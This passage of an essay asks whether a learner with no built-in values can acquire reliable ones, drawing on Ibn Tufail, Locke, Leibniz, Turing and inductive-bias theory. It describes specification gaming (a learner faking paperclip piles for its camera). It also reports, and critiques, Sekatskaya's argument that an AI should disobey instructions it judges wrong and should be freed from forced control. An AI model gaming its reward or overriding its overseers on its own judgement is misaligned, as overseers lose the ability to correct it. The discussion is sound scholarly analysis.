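# Can a Learner With No Built-In Values Acquire Reliable Values From Experience?

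## What it means to start without values

Philosophers have long asked whether a mind that begins empty could acquire good values from experience. Ibn Tufail told a story about such a mind in the twelfth century, and John Locke argued in the seventeenth that every human mind begins empty. The question is now also an engineering one, because companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) mostly do not write a system's values by hand. They train the system on data and feedback and hope that it acquires suitable values. The usual reason, given in *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020), is that human values are too complex to program explicitly, and that philosophers cannot even agree on how to define happiness in other abstract terms, let alone in terms a computer could use. The alternative is value learning, in which an AI system infers or acquires what people value.

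Whether a learner can acquire reliable values from nothing depends on what "nothing" means. Value content is anything in a learner that already favours some outcomes or acts over others, such as hunger, a moral principle, or a reward signal (the number that a training process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour). A blank-slate learner starts with no value content. People who call a mind blank often mean something weaker, such as that it lacks factual beliefs or moral principles. They rarely mean that nothing moves it at all.

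### Facts, principles and motives

Nativists and empiricists have long disagreed about where factual beliefs come from. In *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, Cain explains that a nativist about some body of knowledge holds that it belongs to a person's initial state, or develops from that state without input from the environment, while an empiricist holds that the person gets it from experience. Psychologists have evidence that human infants start with some knowledge. In a 1985 experiment that Cain describes, four-month-olds watched a screen swing through 180 degrees until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a block in the screen's path. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the block than when the block stopped it, as if they already expected hidden objects to go on existing. But whatever infants know, a learner can clearly acquire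 facts it did not start with if it has some input and some way of learning from it.

A mind can lack moral principles and still have many motives. A newborn presumably has no principles about keeping promises, but it recoils from bitter tastes. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, uses "innate" to mean "unlearned" and counts this aversion as innate, but points out that experience can reverse it, since people learn to enjoy bitter food, as they do chili. So a creature with drives but no principles has a starting point for developing values, though those values may end up very different from its original drives. Whether it would develop principles worth having is an open question, and most of the disagreement about blank-slate learners is about this.

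There is a fairly strong argument, which Petersen traces to Aristotle and David Hume, that a learner cannot acquire motivation if it starts with none. Learning differs from arbitrary change. If a cosmic ray rearranges someone's brain, that person has learned nothing, even if the brain works better afterwards. To learn is to adjust in response to feedback, and feedback measures the distance between how things are and how they should be. A system that learns a goal must therefore already have a standard for judging that goal. That standard is its final goal, which it seeks for its own sake, and the new goal is only a means to it. Petersen's example is AlphaZero, which received the rules of chess and played against itself for a few hours. It came to value its queen above its knights, but it would give up the queen at once to win the game.

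Petersen reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same point about reinforcement learning, which is training in which behaviour followed by higher reward becomes more likely. On Bostrom's account, the learner only gets better at estimating what leads to reward, and the reward function doesn't change. Bostrom also gives the example of a machine whose fixed goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The machine has to find out what those values are, but the goal of realising them is built in from the start.

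The argument is less decisive for neural networks because it shows only that a standard must exist somewhere, and that standard may lie outside the learner. During training, the training procedure computes the error and alters the network to reduce it. The network need not represent the reward or pursue it. So a network could begin with no motivation and end with some, and what it ends up pursuing could differ from what the reward signal measured. Training still depends on a standard, however, because someone chose what to reward.

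### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed that researchers program something like a child's mind and then educate it, instead of trying to program an adult mind. He guessed that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

Turing's learning machine still needed a little built-in mechanism. Its builder had to construct it so that events shortly before a punishment signal became less likely to happen again, and events that led up to a reward signal became more likely to. Turing added that this does not presuppose any feelings in the machine. The design still includes some value content, because the difference between reward and punishment is in place before the first lesson.

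Turing also thought that rewards and punishments could only be part of the teaching. If a teacher can communicate in no other way, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. So the machine needed other, "unemotional" channels through which a teacher could give it orders in some language.

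Turing left open how much more to build in. One option was to keep the machine as simple as possible, and another was to give it a complete system of logic, including propositions that he called imperatives, and make it act automatically once it had classed an imperative as well established. If the teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine has stored the proposition that everything the teacher says is true, it does the homework. The step from accepting an order to acting on it is built in rather than taught. Selection was another source of values in the plan, because the experimenter would try out one child machine after another and keep the better ones, which Turing compared to natural selection.

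Alan Turing taught one "child machine" a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He wanted a machine that could pass for human in conversation, and the curriculum he sketched included little moral instruction beyond obedience.

### How developers make a present-day system

A modern language model starts out closer to blank than Turing's machine did. Its making goes roughly like this:

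1. Engineers choose a design for a neural network and set its weights, the very many adjustable numbers that determine what it does, to random values.
2. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of text. After each batch of guesses, the training procedure shifts the weights a little so that the correct continuation becomes more likely.
3. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, on human or AI feedback about its answers, and on rewards, all of which shape how it behaves.

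The AI company Anthropic outlined the later stages of training in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The training data combined public internet text, other public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. After pretraining, Anthropic gave the models "substantial post-training", with the goal of producing an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in what it calls Claude's constitution. The company also engages workers who help improve its models by, among other things, selecting the answers they prefer.

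A network starts with random weights, which contain no drives or principles. Pretraining scores it only on whether it predicts text correctly, but people wrote most of that text, and it is full of praise, blame, advice and excuses. Developers then guide post-training with a written statement of intended values and a large number of human preferences. Almost everything they do to the network after it is initialized therefore conveys some values.

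### Why a learner needs a bias

A learner needs one more kind of starting content. Suppose a learner has to tell acceptable acts from wrong ones using three yes/no features: whether the act causes pain, whether the person affected agreed to it, and whether it happens in secret. These features give eight kinds of act, and a teacher has labelled five of them.

| Painful? | Agreed to? | Secret? | Acceptable? |
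|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | yes | no (a dentist drilling a tooth) | not seen |
| yes | yes | yes (a secret tattoo) | not seen |
| no | no | yes (reading someone's diary on the sly) | not seen |

Each of the three unseen cases could be a yes or a no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to complete the table, and all eight fit the lessons perfectly. The dentist's drilling is acceptable in four of them and unacceptable in the other four, and the same is true of the tattoo and the diary. A learner that treats all the completions alike can therefore only guess. More lessons would not help it with the cases that remain unseen. After a sixth label, four completions remain, split evenly on each unseen case, and after a seventh, two remain, one with a yes and one with a no. No method of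 guessing does better than another on average, because whichever answers the learner gives for the three cases, it makes no mistakes in one of the eight completions, one mistake in three, two in three, and three in one.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use a puzzle of the same form, about bowls of oatmeal, with two unseen cases instead of three. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise it to show that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged evenly over every possible way of labelling the cases.

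An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. One way to supply it is a prior, which is what the learner treats as more or less likely before it sees the evidence. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes "soft" biases, which favour some solutions without ruling any out. For example, a program that fits curves to points might allow very wiggly curves but penalise each extra wiggle. Given points on a straight line, it would draw the line, although countless wigglier curves pass through the same points.

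Wilson also sets out a formula for how much the prior matters. Let h be a rule the learner has settled on, P(h) the prior probability of that rule, n the number of independent examples, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For errors measured between 0 and 1,

expected error ≤ error on the examples + √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ].

Seven yes/no features give 128 cases and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible rules. Suppose a learner's rule fits 64 examples without a mistake. If the prior is spread evenly over all the rules, the formula with δ at 5% guarantees only an error below about 0.85, which is worse than guessing. If the learner's rule instead had a prior probability of one in a thousand, the guarantee would improve to about 0.28.

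Mingard, Rees and colleagues ran experiments on problems of this size in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They trained networks on 64 of the 128 cases and tested them on the rest. A learner with no bias, which picked at random among the roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ rules that fitted the training cases, did no better than chance. Ordinary networks did far better when the true rule was simple. The researchers could also weaken the networks' bias toward simple rules by changing how widely the random starting weights varied, and performance on simple rules then fell markedly. All the networks did badly on very complex rules. A network with random weights therefore has no values, but it is already biased toward simple rules.

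But a learner can prefer simple rules without preferring good ones. In the table above, the simplest rule that fits the five lessons is that painful acts are wrong. Under this rule, the dentist acts wrongly and the diary-reader does not. A slightly longer rule, that an act is wrong if it is painful and nobody agreed to it, gives the right answer for the dentist but not for the diary-reader. The learner needs an even longer rule to judge both correctly, and nothing in the five lessons favours it.

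Researchers disagree about how specific a bias has to be. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that one universal bias, towards patterns with short descriptions, could succeed in all interesting problem domains, so designers would not need to supply special knowledge for each. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a study of the idealised prediction method behind that argument, takes a more sceptical view. It argues that every learning method, including deep networks, has restrictive assumptions, and that identifying a network's simplicity bias only begins to explain why the network succeeds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald warn against reading the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that all methods are equally unjustified. Nobody has to accept the premise that every possible world should be weighed evenly, which in effect assumes that learning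 is impossible.

None of them defends a learner with no bias at all, and neither do empiricists about the human mind. As Carruthers remarks, "one cannot, from nothing, learn how to learn". So the question is which starting content a learner needs. How much of that content must be values is a separate question, because a preference for simple hypotheses favours no outcome in the world over any other.

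### What would count as success

Here, values are reliable if they match the intended values, hold in new situations, and persist under strong pressure to score well.

The most obvious test is whether the learner's values match the intended ones, but this test has problems. Turing expected that a teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine, and such a teacher can compare only behaviour. Behaviour is weak evidence, since both of the shorter rules about pain agree with the teacher on all five lessons. The values of the people to be matched are no easier to infer, since there is a proof that behaviour alone, without added assumptions, does not determine what a person prefers. A match is also only as good as the intended values, so a pupil who perfectly absorbs a cruel teacher's values would pass. Petersen treats the choice of which values to aim for as a separate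 problem, and it would remain even if the learning worked flawlessly.

The test of new situations is whether learned values still hold in circumstances the learner has not met before. Rohin Shah's 2018 post *What is ambitious value learning?* considers a plan to learn an explicit utility function from human behaviour and have an AI system maximise it. The function would score outcomes by how much people care about them. Shah lists distributional shift as one of the practical obstacles, in which circumstances change and the function learned under the old ones no longer holds. Unlimited data from every situation anyone could simulate would remove the problem, but real training never has that.

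Pressure is a different problem because the learner can get better at scoring while the circumstances stay the same. Specification gaming means earning a high reward in a way that the designers did not want. Petersen imagines a learner that is rewarded for seeing huge piles of paperclips and tapes a picture of paperclips in front of its own camera. A system that can revise its goals can also drift towards goals that are easier to satisfy, much as people decide that something they cannot have was not worth wanting. The rule about pain and agreement has the same weakness. If training checks for agreement by looking for a signature, a learner under enough pressure will get very good at obtaining signatures.

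## What Ibn Tufail and Locke said about the unfurnished mind

Ibn Tufail, in *Hayy Ibn Yaqzân*, and John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), wrote the classic descriptions of the unfurnished mind. Ibn Tufail imagined a child without teachers, language or human company, while Locke denied that people are born with the ideas and principles other philosophers considered innate. Both writers left the child its appetites, so neither described a fully blank slate. They therefore had to explain how a creature that starts with appetites ends up with duties, and their explanations differed.

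### Hayy's first attachments

Ibn Tufail was a physician from southern Spain who became court physician to the caliph in Marrakech. Sebastian Günther, in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Ibn Tufayl on Learning and Spirituality without Prophets and Scriptures*, translates the name of his hero, Hayy ibn Yaqzan, as "Living, Son of Wakeful". Simon Ockley, who translated the book into English in 1708 as *The Improvement of Human Reason*, wrote in his preface that Ibn Tufail wanted to show that human capacity, "unassisted by any External Help", can learn about nature and go on to discover God, the immortality of the soul and everything necessary for salvation. Hayy's solitude serves this purpose by keeping instruction away from him, but it doesn't remove his wants.

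Ibn Tufail gives two accounts of how the child, Hayy, came to be on an uninhabited island. In one, a princess who has married in secret sets her baby afloat in a chest to hide him from her jealous brother, the king. In the other, Hayy has no parents and forms inside a mass of fermenting clay. The second account comes closest to describing a mind that inherits nothing, but even here Ibn Tufail builds in a preference. The spirit that shapes the body needs "a sense both of what was convenient for him, and what was hurtful", so that it can attract the one and repel the other.

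The two accounts agree from here on. The infant cries with hunger, and a roe deer that has lost her fawn hears him and suckles him. Soon he cries whenever she stays away longer than usual, wanting her company as well as her milk. She leads him to fruit trees, cracks hard shells with her teeth, shades him from the sun and covers him at night. He learns the calls deer use to ask for help or summon each other.

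As he grows, he comes to desire some things and dislike others "even when they were absent". This is the first change experience makes to his values, and a modest one, since he can now want fruit he cannot see. He also compares himself with the other animals, which have fur, horns and speed and beat him in every quarrel over food. Their tails and hair also cover parts of the body he has to leave bare. When he is nearly seven, he despairs of ever growing such things, and in his distress he makes himself a covering of leaves and a stick to fight with. The lost fruit explains why he wants a weapon, but not why he wants to cover himself, which nobody has ever told him to do. Ibn Tufail seems to assume that any child who made the comparison would feel the same.

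When the roe grows old, Hayy leads her to the best pasture and picks the sweetest fruit for her, as she once did for him. This could be affection, gratitude or plain imitation. Her death leaves him "ready to dye for grief" and prompts his first scientific investigation. He knows that a finger in his ear blocks his hearing until he takes it out, so he supposes that something is obstructing a vital organ in her chest. He has never seen an animal in this state recover by itself, so he cuts her open with flint and splinters of cane, hoping to remove the obstruction and revive her. He finds one chamber of her heart empty and concludes that whatever he loved had lived there and has gone.

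Soon afterwards Hayy sees a raven kill another raven and bury it. He tells himself that the bird did well to bury its companion, "though he did ill in killing him". No one has taught Hayy about killing, and Ibn Tufail doesn't give any reasoning behind the verdict. Hayy also grows fond of the other deer because they resemble his mother. But he ties down a wild animal and dissects it alive to find out whether a living heart contains heat, and he later does the same to animals of every sort. By the age of twenty-one he is a superb anatomist who wears the skins of his subjects, and Ibn Tufail mentions no remorse. So a deep attachment to one animal and two decades among the others have not given Hayy a rule against hurting them.

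Ibn Tufail calls some of Hayy's motives innate. Hayy reaches out to touch his first fire because of a boldness that God implanted in him. When he later sees another man, he chases him, which Ibn Tufail attributes to an "innate desire" to find out what is true.

### How Hayy derives a duty to help

Hayy comes to care for living things in general through astronomy. By thirty-five he has reasoned that the world, whether it had a beginning or has always existed, needs a maker without a body. He then comes to love this being, and Ibn Tufail explains how such a desire can arise. He holds that people don't long for what they have never perceived, as a man born blind doesn't long for sights, but do long for what they have perceived and lost. The more perfect the object, the stronger the longing. Hayy has glimpsed something perfect, so he concludes that his happiness lies in beholding it without interruption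 and that losing it would be endless misery.

This is a serious proposal about how experience can create a new desire, but it still relies on two things that Hayy did not learn. He has to long more for what is more perfect, and he has to care about his own happiness.

Hunger, cold and the cries of animals keep interrupting his contemplation, so he looks for someone who does it better. The animals on the island only eat, mate and look for shade. He turns to the sky, and he reaches his duties roughly as follows:

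1. The stars and planets move regularly and show no decay, and he suspects that they have minds. If he has an immaterial mind in spite of his needy, perishable body, they are even more likely to have one. Nothing distracts them, so they must behold God all the time.
2. The vital spirit in his own heart is such an even blend of the elements that it tends neither upwards nor downwards. In this it resembles the heavenly bodies.
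3. No other animal on the island seems to know God, so he alone is akin to the heavenly bodies, and it is "a duty necessarily incumbent upon him" to imitate them.
4. The heavenly bodies give warmth and light to the things below them. If he is to imitate them, he must help plants and animals.

Hayy also resembles the animals because he has a body, and he resembles God because part of him can know God. He therefore imitates the animals, the heavenly bodies and God. Imitating the animals means eating and sheltering just enough to stay alive. Imitating the heavenly bodies brings him most of the way to the vision he wants, and imitating God brings him to the vision itself.

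Hayy's rules about food show how much he can work out from this reasoning. Eating a living thing opposes its maker's work by stopping it from reaching the perfection the maker intended. He would prefer not to eat at all, but he considers himself nobler than his food, so starving himself would oppose the maker even more. He therefore looks for the food that does the least harm. He prefers the flesh of fully ripe fruit, and he keeps the seeds and avoids dropping them on rock or salty ground. If he can't find any, he eats nuts or green plants, choosing the most plentiful and fastest-growing kinds, and he never pulls up a root. He takes eggs or animals only when he can get nothing else, and only from the most common species, so that he does not wipe one out. He stops when he is no longer hungry and does not eat again until weakness interferes with his exercises.

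He is just as thorough about helping. He moves anything that blocks a plant's sunlight, separates two plants that have grown into each other without hurting either, and waters whatever is drying out. Although he used to cut animals open alive, he now rescues them from predators and snares, pulls out thorns, cleans their eyes and ears, and feeds them. He also clears stones from blocked streams.

But the same premises also produce duties that hardly anyone would call moral. The heavenly bodies are bright and pure, so Hayy scrubs his nails and teeth and perfumes his clothes. They move in circles, so he walks around the island, runs around his house and spins until he is dizzy. His argument for watering a plant is as good as his argument for spinning, because both depend on the belief that the heavenly bodies have minds worth imitating. Someone who stopped believing this would have no reason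 to do either. Ibn Tufail mentions that Hayy feels compassion for the creatures he helps, but compassion is not part of the argument.

Hayy's habit of caring for plants and animals is also not a reliable value, because he abandons it at the next stage of his own reasoning. When he moves on to imitating God, who has no body, he decides that this care is a bodily attribute he still has to shed, since he needs his body to see and serve them. He gives up compassion along with the spinning, and sits in his cave with his eyes shut, sometimes for days without food. He had helped them as a means to the vision, so he stops when helping gets in the way, much as AlphaZero will give up its queen to win the game.

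When Hayy is about fifty, a religious man named Asâl comes to the island in search of solitude. Asâl offers him food. Hayy refuses it because of his rules, then eats some because he wants to know Asâl and is afraid of annoying him, and later regrets it. Asâl teaches him to speak and tells him about the religion of his own country. Hayy accepts its account of God and takes up prayer and fasting, but he cannot see the point of its laws on trade, alms and theft. He thinks people who understood things properly would not want riches and so would not need such laws. Reasoning like his may be able to find true values, but before Asâl came he had never met anyone he could trade with, rob or make a promise to, so he had had no occasion to think about justice.

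Hayy then feels pity again, this time for mankind, and again Ibn Tufail gives no argument for it. Hayy sails with Asâl to teach Asâl's countrymen the truth. They treat him politely, but the more he explains, the more they dislike him. He had supposed that all people were sincere and clear-headed, but he concludes that most are neither. He apologises to their ruler, Salâmân, tells the people to keep to the religious law they already have, and goes home to his cave.

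### Whether Locke knew the tale

Locke could easily have read about Hayy. In 1671 the university printer at Oxford issued *Philosophus autodidactus* ("The Self-Taught Philosopher"), which set the Arabic text beside a Latin translation by Edward Pococke the younger. Pococke belonged to Christ Church, Locke's college. Ockley records that Pococke's father, Oxford's professor of Oriental languages, wrote the preface. Locke's *Essay* came out nineteen years after the translation.

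It is conjecture that Locke read the book and that it shaped his view of the mind. Ibrahim Kalin, in Daily Sabah's *Hayy ibn Yaqdhan and the European Enlightenment* (2018), concedes that the evidence is circumstantial but still thinks Locke "must have seen it". Writers who assert an influence usually rely on Russell's *The impact of 'The Philosophus Autodidactus'* (1994), a study of the Pocockes, Locke and the Quakers. Günther's list of European authors who read the book, or may have, includes Lessing, Voltaire and Defoe but not Locke, though a short survey could easily omit him.

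One passage by Locke does resemble the tale. In *Other considerations concerning Innate Principles, both Speculative and Practical*, a chapter of the *Essay*, he imagines a colony of young children on an island without fire. They would have no notion of fire, and perhaps none of God until one of them investigated the causes of things, which "would easily lead him to the notion of a God". Hayy's story also has an island, a first encounter with fire and a child who reasons his way to God. But unlike Hayy, Locke's children have each other, and the one who makes the discovery succeeds in teaching the rest. Locke names his sources for many of his other examples but not for this one, and a philosopher who wanted to cut children off from received opinion might well think of an island without borrowing it from the tale.

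Locke did not need Ibn Tufail for the image of a blank surface, either. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz attributed the blank writing tablet to Aristotle, in a passage that Roinila quotes in *Common Notions and Instincts as Sources of Moral Knowledge*.

### Locke's case against innate moral principles

At the start of the *Essay*'s second book, Locke asks the reader to suppose that the mind is "white paper, void of all characters, without any ideas". By an idea he means anything a person can think about, such as whiteness, motion, an elephant or an army. He says all ideas come from experience, which is either sensation of outside things or reflection on what one's own mind is doing. A child who saw only black and white until adulthood would have no more idea of scarlet than someone who has never eaten a pineapple has of its taste.

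Locke thinks that the mind has no ideas before experience, but that God has equipped people to perceive, remember, compare and reason. *Other considerations concerning Innate Principles* compares the unfurnished mind to the unclothed body, since people have the means to furnish one and clothe the other. Locke also allows that newborns may have faint ideas of hunger, thirst, warmth and pain, but he attributes these to what they felt in the womb.

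Locke deals with morality in *No Innate Practical Principles* (1690), the third chapter of the first book in most editions. A practical principle is one that guides action, such as that people should keep their agreements. Defenders of innate principles usually argued that everyone accepts them. Locke replies that not everyone does, even in the case of justice, which seems the best candidate because thieves keep faith with one another. A highwayman who deals fairly with his partner will rob the next honest man he meets, so he cannot hold justice as a principle. He follows it within the gang because the gang would otherwise fall apart.

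Locke rejects the objection that the robber accepts justice in his heart and merely fails to act on it, because he has always thought "the actions of men the best interpreters of their thoughts". This is a large assumption, since people plainly do some things that they believe to be wrong. Locke deals with such cases by distinguishing secret or shamefaced wrongdoing, which shows some respect for the rule, from wrongdoing that a whole society permits openly, without shame or blame, which shows none.

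Locke then lists many such societies. Some of his examples come from lurid travellers' tales that are hard to believe, but one is closer to home. If any rule were innate, he says, it would be that parents should preserve their children, yet the Greeks and Romans left unwanted infants outdoors to die and nobody condemned them for it. So the rule does not move everyone to act. Nor does everyone know it as a truth. A command is neither true nor false, so it would first have to be restated as the claim that parents have a duty to preserve their children. Understanding a duty requires the ideas of a law, a lawmaker and a punishment, and Locke thinks it obvious that babies have none of these.

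Even universal agreement would not show that an idea is innate. Locke points out that practically everyone has the idea of fire, and nobody thinks they were born with it.

Locke also argues that people can sensibly ask for reasons for moral rules. It would be silly to ask why a thing cannot both be and not be, but someone first told to treat others as he would like them to treat him could sensibly ask why, and whoever proposed the rule would owe him an answer. Locke gives the example of keeping promises. Asked why we should keep them, a Christian will say that God requires it, a follower of Thomas Hobbes that the state will punish anyone who doesn't, and an ancient philosopher that breaking a promise is beneath human dignity. All three accept the rule, but each derives it from something else. Locke infers that the rule is not where moral knowledge begins.

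Because Locke denies that moral principles are innate, he has to explain why so many people feel certain that theirs are. He says that adults instil doctrines into children before the children can judge them, "for white paper receives any characters". The children grow up among people who treat the doctrines as beyond question. Since they cannot remember learning them, they conclude that God or nature put them there. In this way "the superstition of a nurse" can become a sacred principle. Conscience does not protect against this, because Locke thinks it is only a person's own opinion about what he has done, and people with equally strong consciences pursue opposite things. A mind that starts blank is therefore as easy to mislead as to teach, and the quality of its values depends on the teacher unless the learner later examines them. Locke expects few people to do so, since most are too busy,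 too lazy or too frightened of their neighbours.

### The desires Locke left in place

Locke concedes during this argument that nature has put into people "a desire of happiness and an aversion to misery", and that these are innate practical principles. They operate constantly in everyone, at all ages. From the first moments of sensation, some things are welcome to a child and others are not. Locke insists that this does not damage his case, because these are inclinations of the appetite and not truths stamped on the understanding. He also uses these desires as evidence against innate moral knowledge, because people who had such knowledge would feel it working in them all the time, as they feel the desires.

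So Locke's learner starts with a good deal of value content, but Locke does not think it points towards morality. The appetites, left to themselves, "would carry men to the overturning of all morality". As evidence, he cites soldiers sacking a captured town, who rob, rape and murder for sport once they have no punishment or censure to fear. Moral laws have to restrain such desires, and can do so only through rewards and punishments that outweigh what a person expects to gain by breaking the law.

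Locke also thinks that people can discover the moral law by using their faculties properly. He calls this a law of nature, which people do not know at first, and distinguishes it from an innate law, which would be in the mind from the beginning. He says moral rules are "capable of demonstration" and as certain as the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, though less obvious than the axioms. He does not give the demonstration in this chapter, but he says that the true ground of morality can only be the will of a God "who sees men in the dark" and has the power to punish anyone.

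Together, these ideas give a fairly complete account of how a person with no moral principles could come to act morally. The person wants to be happy, reasons that God exists and has laid down laws, and sees that disobedience will lead to misery. Hayy also wants happiness and discovers God by reasoning, but he expects to become happy by growing more like God, while Locke's person expects happiness as a reward for obedience.

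Locke's account depends heavily on God seeing and punishing what people do in secret, because a person who behaves well only to avoid punishment has no reason to do so when nobody can see. Human authorities miss a great deal, and Locke says that most people give little thought to hell. He partly makes up for this weakness by arguing that God has tied virtue to public happiness, so everyone gains when others keep the rules. This explains why people praise honesty, but it gives them much less reason to be honest when they could profit from a lie. Locke observes that people commend the golden rule more than they practise it.

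### Leibniz's reply

Leibniz answered Locke almost point by point in the *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue in which Philalethes speaks for Locke and Theophilus for Leibniz. He wrote it in 1704, the year Locke died, but it wasn't published until 1765.

Leibniz's main reply is that Locke misunderstands what "innate" means. Leibniz compares the mind to a block of marble whose veins already mark out the shape of Hercules. A sculptor still has to uncover the figure, but the marble already contains it in a way that it doesn't contain other shapes. Roinila explains that Leibniz thinks innate truths are in people in the same sense, as inclinations or dispositions that experience prompts them to notice. The fact that people have to learn moral truths, and that many never do, therefore doesn't show that those truths aren't innate. Leibniz thinks children and uneducated people show few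 signs of them because bodily needs take up their attention. He also doesn't rest his case on universal agreement, so Locke's list of cruel customs is a much weaker objection. A society that abandons its infants may have failed to discover the moral truths innate in its members.

But this reply makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against an innate principle. Leibniz calls all of arithmetic and geometry innate, including theorems nobody has thought of yet. Philalethes objects that this seems to be only a capacity to learn, which Locke never denied. Theophilus answers that it is more than a capacity, because the mind has a special affinity with some truths and accepts them easily.

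That answer is at least falsifiable. If minds are like veined marble, some moral rules should be easier to teach than others, whoever does the teaching. If they are like white paper, a nurse should be able to teach a child any rule as easily as any other. Only a marble-like mind would have an inductive bias about morality. Neither philosopher had evidence on this question beyond anecdotes and introspection.

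Leibniz also seizes on Locke's concession that the desire for happiness is innate. He argues that when a person puts such an inclination into words, it becomes a practical truth, and that if the inclination is innate then so is the truth. His one correction is that instinct aims only at present joy, and that it takes reason to look ahead to happiness, which is lasting joy. Both men believe that people begin life drawn to pleasure and repelled by pain, so this part of the dispute is largely about words. Leibniz more or less admits this when he says that he will not quarrel with anyone who prefers to use "innate" more narrowly.

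Locke and Leibniz disagree more seriously about whether people begin with anything else. Leibniz adds an instinct that leads people to love one another, which is missing from Locke's account of what is innate. The difference shows in what they say about the robbers. When Philalethes says that thieves keep faith only because their gang needs it, Theophilus replies that justice takes hold in everybody this way, since people cannot survive or do well without it. But he adds that people who are just only because of their own needs in this life are not much better than the gang. He wants them to take satisfaction in justice itself and thinks they can.

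Leibniz therefore treats reason and instinct as two routes to moral knowledge. On Roinila's reading, they can reach the same conclusions independently, and instinct can guide a person when reasoning has not yet produced an answer. Such guidance matters because Leibniz, unlike Locke, does not expect moral reasoning to be as certain as geometry, since it deals with contingent facts, which only God could analyse completely. Instinct would also give a person who stopped fearing punishment some inclination to treat others well. In Locke's account, such a person would have little to guide them except appetite, like the soldiers in the captured town.

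## The view that reasoning leads to the right values

Locke believed that people could prove moral rules as firmly as they prove theorems about triangles. If he was right, a learner would not need to start with any moral values, because it could work them out by reasoning. A child who has learned to count can later discover that there is no largest prime number without anyone building that fact into her or training her to accept it.

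Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, makes the same comparison for AI. It doesn't matter whether a human, an AI or an extraterrestrial finds a correct proof, because all of them will reach the same result. If moral truths are like this, engineers don't have to settle which values are correct before they build a machine. They can build a good reasoner and learn ethics from it, as they might learn mathematics from a better mathematician.

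The comparison needs some evidence that reason can judge what people want, and not only how they try to get it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) quotes a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit that realists often use. A man cares about his own pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He need not be wrong about any fact, but most people would say he is making a mistake, and that he would see it if he thought harder. Someone who accepts that the day doesn't affect how bad a pain is may then wonder why it should matter whose pain it is. A realist can hope to reach much of morality this way.

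People seem to revise their goals by thinking about them. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suggest that even someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up. They expect an intellect far beyond ours to be able to do the same.

### The argument, premise by premise

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses a version of the argument that he credits to Häggström. With its hidden steps written out, it goes like this:

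1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Philosophers call this moral realism.
2. Reasoning can discover which moral claims are true.
3. Any reasoner that is capable enough will have what it takes to discover them.
4. Anyone who knows that she ought to do something is moved to do it. Philosophers call this moral internalism.
5. This motive is strong enough to win against whatever else she wants.

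It follows that a capable enough reasoner will act rightly, whatever it wanted at the start.

People who compare ethics with mathematics often assume, without saying so, internalism, the view that judging that one ought to do something brings some motivation to do it. The comparison doesn't support this view. A mathematician who proves that there is no largest prime doesn't have to act on the result, but someone who proves that she ought to give away half her income still has to give it away.

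Internalism is also less popular than realism. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is and how anyone could know about it) accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% did so for internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

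### Two routes to "natural alignment"

In a November 2026 paper, Sekatskaya uses "natural alignment" for an AI that keeps its designers' values without anyone forcing it to, or that arrives at human morality by itself. She thinks this could happen through moral realism or convergent evolution.

On the realist route, the AI discovers objective moral values and adopts them. Sekatskaya gives this only "a decent chance" even if realism is true, because what the values are and how anyone discovers them remain open questions. She also thinks that a free agent can know its duty and ignore it, whereas nobody can break a law of physics, and that praise and blame would make no sense if agents had to follow their duties. This fits badly with her conclusion that an AI with real agency would depart from human values only where humans had got the moral truth wrong, since such an AI could also depart from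 them by ignoring its duty.

Even if the realist route led an AI to the right values, its designers might not like the result. Sekatskaya holds that an AI would be morally obliged to disobey instructions it found to conflict with the moral truth. Its values would then be better than the ones its designers intended. Designers who could not follow its reasoning would find it hard to tell its disobedience from a malfunction.

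Sharks and dolphins evolved streamlined bodies separately because both have to move through water. Sekatskaya suggests that intelligent social beings may similarly arrive at the same norms through convergent evolution, because a group without a rule against killing its own members is likely to die out. This explanation does not require moral truths. An agent would follow the norms to keep benefiting from cooperation, but only if it already wants to survive, and only as long as it needs the others. A rule against killing group members also protects humans only if the AI counts them as members of its group.

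Sekatskaya acknowledges that a very capable AI might delete its moral sense once it no longer needed people. She replies with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill", which makes whoever takes it stop caring about babies. People with a moral sense would refuse the pill, even if they were offered a reward and faced no consequences, because they care about babies now. She argues that an AI that identified with its moral sense would refuse to delete it for the same reason, provided that people stopped controlling it by force and gave it rights.

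This plausibly explains why an agent might keep good values, but it applies equally to bad ones. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would refuse a pill that would make it compassionate. The moral sense that Sekatskaya's AI protects comes from human text and training, so reasoning did not produce it from nothing.

### Hume on duties and motives

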